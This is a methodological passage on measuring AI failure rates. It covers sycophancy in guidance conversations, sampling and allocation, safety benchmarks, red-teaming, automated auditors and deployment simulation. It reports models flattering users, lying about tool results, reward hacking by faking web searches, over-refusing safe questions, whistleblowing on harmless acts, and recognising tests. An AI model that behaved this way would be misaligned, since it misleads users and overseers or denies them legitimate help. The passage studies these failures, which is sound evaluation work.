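OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also relies on prompts built around past failures, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Neither the August report nor the safety, health and alignment sections of the Astra report have a separate heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results, or cover part of it under emotional reliance. But the two failures are different, because an assistant can praise a user's bad business plan without making the user dependent on the assistant.

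MentalHealthBench, a more recent addition, covers some of the ordinary conversations in which people ask for advice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations of AI in mental health had focused on emergencies rather than the full range of conversations. People also ask about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. OpenAI developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, include it alongside the simulated conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes a test called Blocker Deception, one of a group of tests of whether a model deceives users. OpenAI has also piloted replaying real conversations with a new model before release.

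### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

A developer that knows how often each kind of conversation occurs, and how often the model fails in it, can calculate what a given mix of prompts would hide. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides some of these numbers for its assistant, Claude. The researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A language model then picked out 37,657 conversations, about 6 percent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

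The researchers sorted the conversations into nine domains. Health and wellness made up 27 percent, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. Another automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Typical failures included agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

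The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of all the guidance conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

Relationships therefore contribute 12% × 25% = 3 percentage points of the overall 9, or a third of all the sycophantic conversations. In numbers, that is about 1,130 out of 3,390. (Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 38 percent.) The other domains contribute the remaining 6 points from 88 percent of the conversations, so their average rate is 6 / 0.88, or about 6.8 percent. If a test's share of relationship prompts is r, and the other domains keep their relative proportions, the test will measure a rate of

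25 × r + 6.8 × (1 − r) percent.

| Share of relationship prompts in the test | Measured rate of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| 12%, as in real use | 9.0% |
| Half | 15.9% |
| All | 25.0% |

The same model could thus have a published rate of 7 or 16 percent, depending on who collected the prompts. If a tester gave the nine domains equal weight, relationships and spirituality alone would contribute 7 percentage points to the rate.

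Sycophancy in relationship conversations would barely affect the score on a test that sampled everything people use Claude for. Sycophantic relationship conversations make up about 1 in 570 of the 639,000 conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Fixing all of them would raise the overall pass rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Why relationship conversations have a higher rate

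Anthropic looked for causes and found that users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without.

If pushback raised the rate of sycophancy from 9 to 18 percent in every domain, 6 percentage points more pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy, but the rate for relationships is 18 points above the average for the other domains. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or something else about them matters more, such as the one-sided accounts that users give. The comparison also doesn't prove that pushback causes sycophancy, because people may object more often in conversations that are already difficult.

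Pushback matters to a test designer even if it explains only part of the difference, because a single-message prompt can't test whether a model abandons a sound opinion after the user objects. A test could include many relationship questions and still miss this kind of sycophancy.

### Which failure to train on first

Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but Anthropic says it chose to work on relationships first because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships account for 3 percentage points of the overall rate and spirituality accounts for fewer, so spirituality can make up at most about 8 percent of the guidance conversations.

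Counting cases this way treats every sycophantic reply as equally harmful. If spirituality made up 4 percent of the conversations, it would contribute 1.5 points, half as many as relationships, and should rank first only if a sycophantic reply there did more than twice as much harm. Severity could also change the order of other domains. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions about law, parenting, health and finance, including some about medication doses and infant care. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for these domains.

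The order would matter less if training on one domain also helped in the others, and Anthropic's results suggest that it might. The researchers identified how users push back before Claude gives a sycophantic reply, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios. In training, the model wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well each followed Anthropic's written principles for the model.

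### The stress test and its limits

To check the results, Anthropic collected real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the new models part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies. This makes the test harder because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved across the guidance domains overall.

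In one of the conversations, a user asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, and Mythos Preview declined to give an estimate because it had too little information.

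A halved rate on this test doesn't mean that the 25 percent rate in real use has fallen to 12.5 percent. Anthropic chose the conversations because earlier models had failed in them, and users who press a feedback button may differ from those who don't. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. A model's replies vary, so even an unchanged model would probably do somewhat better on a second try at conversations chosen for its failures. If some of the selected failures came from Opus 4.6, the test put that model at a disadvantage to its successor.

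The study also has no control group. Many things change between one generation of models and the next, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. Comparing two versions of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether their training included the relationship scenarios would have shown much more clearly how much the data helped and whether the benefit spread to other domains.

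Another weakness is that the graders were themselves Claude models. The researchers checked a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations users had permitted them to read. Even a low error rate would change the figures. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 percent of the non-sycophantic conversations in every domain and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 6 percent overall and 23 percent for relationships, and conversations about relationships would make up 44 percent of the sycophantic ones instead of a third. Errors may also vary by domain. A grader that checks for pushback might misclassify a respectful answer about someone's faith as sycophantic, so the 38 percent for spirituality is especially hard to interpret.

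## Stratified and adversarial prompt selection

A random sample contains few examples of a rare failure, such as Claude's sycophancy about relationships, so testers who want to study one have to choose prompts on purpose. In stratified sampling, they fix the number of prompts of each kind in advance and can still calculate how often the model fails in real use. In adversarial selection, they look for prompts on which models fail, which finds more failures for the same effort but doesn't show how often they occur in real use.

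### How stratified sampling works

The tester first divides everything people might send into categories, so that each conversation belongs to exactly one, and estimates each category's share of real use. The next step is allocation, which means deciding how many prompts to test in each category. The tester draws that many at random from each, runs the model, and calculates a separate failure rate for each category. To get the overall rate, the tester multiplies each failure rate by the category's share of real use and adds up the results. This last step is known as weighting back. With a for prevalence and f for the failure rate, as before, the overall rate is

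F = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

and if the draws are independent, its variance is

a₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + a₂²f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂ + … + aₖ²fₖ(1 − fₖ)/nₖ

where n₁ is the number of prompts in category 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The numbers of prompts appear only in the variance, so the allocation affects how precise the overall rate is but doesn't push it up or down. In a plain average, by contrast, the allocation determines the weights.

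Equal allocation gives every category the same number of prompts, and proportional allocation follows the shares of real use. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes each category's number proportional to

a × √(f(1 − f)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail marks. It is largest when the model fails half the time and zero when the model always passes or always fails, in which case one prompt is enough to measure the category's pass rate.

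Neyman's rule can be derived by writing each category's part of the variance as A/n. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that one more prompt reduces this part by A / (n(n + 1)). The tester should move prompts to the categories where an extra one reduces the variance most, until the reductions are about equal. At that point A/n² is nearly the same in every category, so n is proportional to the square root of A. Setting A = a²f(1 − f) gives Neyman's rule. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that setting A = a² gives proportional allocation, which is therefore the best choice for a guarantee that must hold whatever the failure rates are. Neyman's rule can do better, but only with information about those rates.

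### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose category A makes up 99 percent of real use and the model fails on 1 percent of those prompts. Category B makes up the other 1 percent, and the model fails on 30 percent of those. The true overall failure rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.29 percent. The table shows what a tester with 1,000 prompts can expect.

| Allocation | Prompts in A | Prompts in B | Standard error for B, in points | Standard error overall, in points | Plain average of all prompts |
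|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 990 | 10 | 14.5 | 0.345 | 1.29% |
| Neyman | 956 | 44 | 6.9 | 0.326 | 2.28% |
| 90 to 10 | 900 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.332 | 3.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 800 | 200 | 3.2 | 0.350 | 6.8% |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.441 | 15.5% |

With proportional allocation, the tester learns very little about B. Ten prompts produce three failures on average, but one or five would be unsurprising. If an update raised B's failure rate from 30 to 40 percent, the tester couldn't reliably detect the change with ten prompts before and ten after.

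Equal allocation reduces B's standard error from 14.5 points to 2.0, which is small enough to detect that change. But it raises the overall standard error from about 0.35 points to 0.44, because only half the prompts now come from the category that makes up nearly all real use. For most purposes, an allocation between proportional and equal is better than either. With 200 prompts in B, the overall rate is almost as precise as under proportional allocation, and B's standard error is less than a quarter as large.

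If a tester uses equal allocation but doesn't weight the results back, the plain average is 15.5 percent, twelve times the true rate. By the rule for implied severity, using that average means treating a failure in B as 99 times as bad as one in A. A tester might defend that judgment, but the result would be a severity-weighted score rather than a failure rate.

A tester who wants to estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate should multiply each a in Neyman's allocation rule by the severity c. In this example, equal allocation is then best if a failure in B does about 21 times as much harm as one in A.

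### When the inputs to the calculation are wrong

Neyman's rule requires knowing the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. Testers can estimate them from a small pilot, but *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that wrong estimates can make the result less precise than ignoring categories. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make the rule worse than equal allocation.

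In the example, if the pilot uses ten prompts per category, the model has a 90 percent chance of passing all ten in A. The estimated variation in A is then zero, and if the model fails any prompts in B, the rule assigns all the remaining prompts to B. The tester then judges 99 percent of real use from ten prompts, and the overall standard error is about 3.1 points, nine times as large as under proportional allocation.

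*TS-Neyman* avoids a fixed pilot by updating the allocation as results come in. At each step, it draws a plausible value for each category's variation, given the results so far, and assigns the next prompt to the category where that value implies the largest reduction in variance. Ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of several percent, so category A would keep getting prompts. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum number of prompts for every category.

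Errors in the estimated shares of real use are harder to notice. If B really makes up 2 percent of conversations, the true rate is 1.58 percent, but the tester will get an estimate of about 1.29 percent. The standard error will still be small, because the variance formula accounts only for random sampling error.

### Safety tests with equal numbers per category

Many designers of safety tests use equal allocation because some of the most serious requests are rare. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets and found more than three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. They merged the older datasets' categories, had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into them, and read the prompts that didn't fit. They repeated this until four of the researchers agreed that the categories needed no more changes. They ended up with 44 categories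 and assembled ten harmful requests for each, writing new ones where the old datasets had too few.

The score is the share of the 440 requests that a model fulfils, so each topic accounts for 2.3 percent of it. A request for legal advice counts as much as one for help with a crime against a child. How the designers divide topics therefore affects the score even when every topic has the same number of requests. Hate speech and crimes make up 24 of the 44 topics, or 55 percent of the score, while unqualified advice makes up five, or 11 percent. If the researchers had split those five into ten, advice would have accounted for 20 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that users leave out topics they consider acceptable, which is sensible, but two companies that leave out different topics may no longer be able to compare their scores.

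Using only ten prompts per topic also makes each topic's result very uncertain. At a failure rate of 30 percent, the standard error for one topic is 14.5 points, the same as for category B under proportional allocation. The standard error over all 440 prompts is about 2 points, so the test is much better at comparing models overall than at finding which topic is a problem.

The latest version, SORRY-Bench (2025), drops an "Impersonation" category because its definition was ambiguous and most models fulfilled such requests to some extent. It still has 44 topics and 440 basic requests, plus 8,800 rewordings in other styles and languages. A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates models, and Stanford AIMS's database page *SORRY-Bench* classifies the benchmark as saturated. In its sample of 7,200 responses labelled by people, 8 of 31 models gave the same kind of response to every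 item.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has far more prompts per category. Its confidential official set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard, and its practice set has the same numbers. With 1,000 prompts, a 5 percent failure rate has a standard error of 0.7 points. The overall score is the share of responses that break the rules, so sexual content counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1 percent, or 12 bad responses in 12,000. If all 12 were about these weapons, the model would fail 1.2 percent of the prompts on that subject and still get the top grade overall. The benchmark also grades each hazard separately, so those failures would show up there.

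Adding more prompts can't correct a flaw in the scoring. Ghosh and colleagues think the largest source of error is the group of language models that scores the responses. They tuned these models to miss as few violations as possible, so the models also flag many acceptable responses. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a response passes if it includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. A model could give dangerously wrong answers to a thousand medical prompts and pass each time by telling the user to see a doctor.

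MLCommons still numbers the safety benchmark 1.0, although insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) called the French version 1.1. In 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and 109 models tested across the wider AILuminate family.

Neither benchmark's score measures how often a model fails in real use. Estimating that rate would require weighting the categories by how often people make each kind of request, as Yu and colleagues did with self-harm and hateful requests, and using prompts within each category that resemble real ones. Ghosh and colleagues paid companies to write their prompts because collecting real ones from unsuspecting users would be nearly impossible without violating those users' privacy.

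### SycoDrift and the accuracy of category labels

Designers can also stratify by several features at once. For *SycoDrift*, the test that accompanies their study of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues crossed four features of a message in which a user makes a doubtful claim:

- what the claim is about (facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's work or the nature of AI)
- which of seven tactics the user applies to get agreement, such as flattery or time pressure
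- whether the stakes are medium or high
- whether the user seems closed, ambivalent or open to disagreement

This gives 5 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 210 combinations, or cells, with 14 to 16 prompts each and 3,298 in total. A single cell is too small to give a precise failure rate, since a rate of 20 percent measured on 15 prompts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The grid is useful because a tester can compare the roughly 1,100 prompts at one level of openness with those at another, with the subjects, tactics and stakes almost evenly balanced between them.

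Averaged over 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2 percent with closed users, 16.6 percent with ambivalent ones and 14.0 percent with open ones. The three groups are equally large, so the overall average is about 21.6 percent. If only a tenth of real users were closed and the rest were evenly divided between the other two groups, the average would be 17.2 percent. The effect of openness also varied by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had low rates throughout, but its rate was higher with open users (4.1 percent) than with closed ones (1.5 percent).

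All of this assumes that the prompts have the features their labels indicate. A language model wrote the prompts to match those labels, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked one prompt from each cell by asking two other language models to identify its tactics without seeing the labels. Both models found the intended tactic in 75.7 percent of the prompts and called it clear in 51.9 percent. They agreed that it was the dominant tactic in only 23.3 percent.

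Some of that low figure comes from disagreement between the judges, who named the same dominant tactic in only 44.8 percent of cases. But the results for individual tactics suggest that some labels also don't match their prompts. Both judges detected flattery in every prompt that was supposed to contain it, but hostility in only 20 percent. Persistence was never dominant, perhaps because it is hard to show in a single message. A tester who used these labels to report how often models give in to hostile users would mostly be measuring something else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use the labels only to vary the prompts, not to compare the tactics' effects. They also acknowledge that two automated judges can't replace human checks.

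Benchmarks that test abilities need similar checks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a method for auditing benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure.

*SycoDrift* has another limitation that labels can't fix. None of the user claims it tests is valid, and its main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

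### Why a safety test needs harmless prompts

The same problem affects any test made up only of harmful requests. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses everything, such as the chatbot Goody-2, would count as the safest on *SORRY-Bench*. Such a model would also earn the top grade on AILuminate, because a refusal breaks none of the rules. These tests also need prompts that a good model should answer, since a model that refuses everything would refuse any added harmful prompts too.

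*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others cover violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to turn safe questions into unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became one about killing a person. Each safe question in six types has its own unsafe counterpart, while every two safe questions share one in the four types about discrimination and privacy, which makes 200 unsafe questions in all.

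The two versions are worded so similarly that a model that reacts to alarming words will get one of them wrong. A model that refuses everything fails all the safe questions, and one that answers everything fails all the unsafe ones.

*Safe Transformer* (2026) illustrates the benefit. It gives a language model an internal switch that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe. The table compares the original model, the modified one, and two hypothetical models that each treat every prompt the same way.

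| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused | Share of all 450 prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 55.6% |
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% | 71.3% |
| Model with the switch | 32% | 99.5% | 62.0% |

On the unsafe prompts alone, the model with the switch leads by 57.5 points. On the full set, the original model leads, because the order flips when safe prompts make up about 48 percent of the test, and *XSTest* has 56 percent. A combined score therefore depends on another arbitrary mix, so it is better to report the results for safe and unsafe prompts separately.

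Testing on both safe and unsafe prompts can also show whether a model has simply learned to refuse everything. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in a psychologically informed way, and the model then fulfilled almost none of the requests in *SORRY-Bench*. It refused only 3.6 percent of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. But its near-perfect result on *SORRY-Bench* didn't carry over to the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*. It refused just 17 percent of those, while the original model had refused 59 percent.

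In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. In response to this and other criticism, Meta stopped recommending the system prompt, and without it full refusals fell to 14 percent. These percentages don't measure how often Llama 2 refused ordinary users, because the researchers wrote every safe question to look dangerous.

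### What red-teaming finds

In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and adjust their attempts based on its replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They can discover failures that nobody had listed as a category. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, even if it would appear only once in a million randomly sampled conversations.

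How often red-teamers succeed depends on their skill and effort as well as on the model. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used a program that improves its prompts step by step. Its success rate against the same model rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Official AILuminate prompts don't adapt in this way, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted their prompts would get unsafe responses much more often. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models received good or very good AILuminate grades in standard use, but safety fell for every model tested with adversarial prompts.

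None of these percentages is a rate for real use, because most people never try to make a model misbehave. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than the probability of unsafe behaviour. The same caution applies to Anthropic's stress test and OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts.

Whether this is a drawback depends on the type of failure. A person who wants help with a weapon can try hundreds of prompts and share what works, so the main concern is whether any prompt succeeds, which red-teaming tests directly. People who receive flattery usually haven't tried to get it, so its frequency in ordinary conversations matters much more, and a red-teamer's success rate is weak evidence of that frequency.

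### Questions that current models fail

Test designers can also build adversarial selection into a fixed benchmark. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a platform where people try to write questions that a particular model will get wrong but other people will get right. Researchers could then train a better model on those questions and start another round against it. ANLI, one of the benchmarks that Ailem and colleagues reweighted, came from three rounds of a similar process.

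Humanity's Last Exam filtered questions that experts had already written. Its organisers ran each submission through several leading models of the time and sent it on to human reviewers only if the models failed. This solved a problem with older exams, where models were getting nearly everything right and their scores no longer differed much. But low scores on the new exam were partly due to the filter, so they didn't measure how often models fail on expert questions in general.

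Keeping only the questions that an old model fails biases comparisons against that model. In an invented example, an old model correctly answers 8,000 of 10,000 candidate questions. The filter keeps the 2,000 it fails, so it scores zero on the finished test. A new model also answers 8,000 of the candidates correctly, but its mistakes are independent of the old model's. It will score about 80 percent on the finished test, although the two models are equally good on the full collection.

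The finished test also misses most of the new model's weaknesses. The new model fails 2,000 questions, but only about 400 of them are in the test because the filter discarded the other 1,600, which the old model could answer. Real models share many of their mistakes, which reduces the problem. But even if the old model had also failed half of those 2,000 questions, the test would still miss 1,000.

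Adversarial prompts may be specific to the models they were chosen for. PRISM Eval found that methods that worked against one system were often less effective against others. A more capable model can also fulfill harmful requests that weaker ones couldn't understand. Some rewordings in *SORRY-Bench* put the harmful request in a form that is hard to read. Most of the models tested in 2024 responded with nonsense, which counted as a refusal. GPT-4o understood more of these requests, and for two of the four forms it fulfilled 12 and 16 percentage points *more* of them than in plain English. Keeping only prompts that the weaker models fulfilled would have removed many of the prompts that revealed this problem.

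Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail it. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 95 percent of the others correctly. The filter keeps 490 difficult questions and about 200 faulty ones, so 29 percent of the test is wrong. Expert review can remove some of these, but the hardest questions are also the hardest to check. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. (That the two figures match is a coincidence.)

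Filtered tests become outdated as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) among its legacy evaluations, and the current index includes HLE-Diamond instead.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that tests another one in conversation. Petri is an open-source tool for this that Anthropic released in October 2025. It works from seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a situation to explore. For example, the auditor might test whether a model hides a mistake from its employer. The auditor plays the user, simulates any tools the model tries to use, and adjusts to the replies over many turns. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or flattery. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

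This method finds failures that develop over several turns, which single-message tests like AILuminate and *XSTest* can't reveal. It also costs much less than human red-teaming, so developers can repeat it for every new model. In Anthropic's trial, researchers looked at whether models report wrongdoing at a simulated company. Models sometimes tried to do so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

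Although the auditor writes the messages, the list of seed instructions serves as the prompt set, and its mix determines how much each kind of situation counts in a plain average. A situation that no instruction describes will come up only by accident. Because an auditor can adapt its wording to a new model, it becomes outdated more slowly than a filtered set of questions. But people wrote the instructions with known failures in mind, so new kinds of failure may still require new instructions.

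The share of conversations that go wrong doesn't show how often failures happen in real use either, because the auditor is trying to cause them. Comparisons between models are more meaningful, since the auditor uses the same instructions for every model. They aren't exact, though, because each conversation is different and the auditor may happen to press one model harder than another. Repeating each instruction several times reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for an auditor that is systematically better at provoking one model.

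### From a discovered failure to a failure rate

Adversarial and stratified selection work well together, because stratified selection can measure a failure that adversarial selection has found. Suppose red-teamers find that a model gives bad advice in a certain kind of conversation. The developer can make that kind of conversation a category and estimate from usage records that it makes up 0.1 percent of real use. The developer then draws 200 conversations at random from the category and finds that the model fails in 20.

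The failure rate in the category is 10 percent, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Weighted by the category's share of all conversations, this comes to one failure in every 10,000 conversations, with a standard error of about a fifth of that rate. A plain random sample would need about 220,000 conversations to measure the same failure as precisely. The estimate leaves out similar failures in other kinds of conversation, and the developer needs access to real conversations to calculate it.

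## Testing on prompts drawn from real use

A tester with access to real conversations can also use them as the prompt set. The tester then doesn't have to list categories or decide how many prompts each one gets, because each kind of request is weighted by how often people make it. OpenAI now tests some new models this way before release, and its researchers have compared the resulting forecasts with what the models did after release.

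### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list yet.
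4. Settle the list of categories and a grading prompt for each one, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose someone has sent the old model three messages about a rash. The new model is given the whole exchange, including the old model's answers, and writes only the reply to the third message. The method therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

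The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of four reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them come from the GPT-5.4 release. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

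Sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories, so flattery doesn't affect the forecasts even when a real prompt invites it. The closest categories are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. The search for unlisted misbehaviour might detect a sharp rise in flattery, but the study doesn't test this.

### Comparison with Challenging Prompts

OpenAI's safety reports usually give results on a set called Challenging Prompts. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Failure rates on this set are much higher than in real use, and the ratio between the two varies from model to model, as the figures for hateful content show.

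| Model | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 0.011% | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 0.038% | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 0.018% | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |

On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 looked much better than GPT-5.1. In real use, the two models produced hateful content at almost the same rate.

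A developer may only need to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues checked how often each method predicted the direction correctly when the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the types of disallowed content that both methods cover, deployment simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

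Thirteen is a small number of cases, and nine of them come from earlier releases that the researchers simulated after the fact. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the set couldn't predict whether the real rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 of 14 correct for simulation and 9 of 14 for Challenging Prompts.

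Models are also less likely to recognise a test when it uses real conversations instead of prompts written by testers. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use. It classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would therefore have little chance to do so in a simulation.

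### Comparison with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation gave a better estimate in 11 of the 20 categories, but a few large errors made its average score slightly worse than that forecast's. The score measures how surprising the real counts are, given the forecast. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

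| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, which would have been useful to know before release. But it forecast that each of the last three behaviours would fall, and all three rose. Without the errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, simulation would have had the better average score.

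Simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in only 3 of the other 9, as expected, because a no-change forecast is already close when rates change little. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so the average over all 20 is a fair test of the method.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes, they improved the simulation and replaced their forecasts. They later found they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was, so correcting it weakened the case for their own method. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts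 estimates. Simulation still scored better on average in that comparison, but they no longer treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model opens its web browsing tool, uses it only to do arithmetic, and then behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the problem would be nearly solved in GPT-5.4, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Instead, the rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

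Such an error can arise because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one, or because the simulation differs from the real product, for example in how the browsing tool responds. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these replies with ones GPT-5.4 wrote in GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the prompts differed.

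The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They say they have since fixed this.

This suggests that one model's conversations can represent the next model's fairly well when the releases are only months apart. The evidence is weaker for a release that changes what people use the product for. In the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better source.

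The simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting how often it would later occur. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, the automated search found calculator hacking, so running the search before release could have alerted OpenAI. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. If it catches anything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The only evidence so far of the search's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

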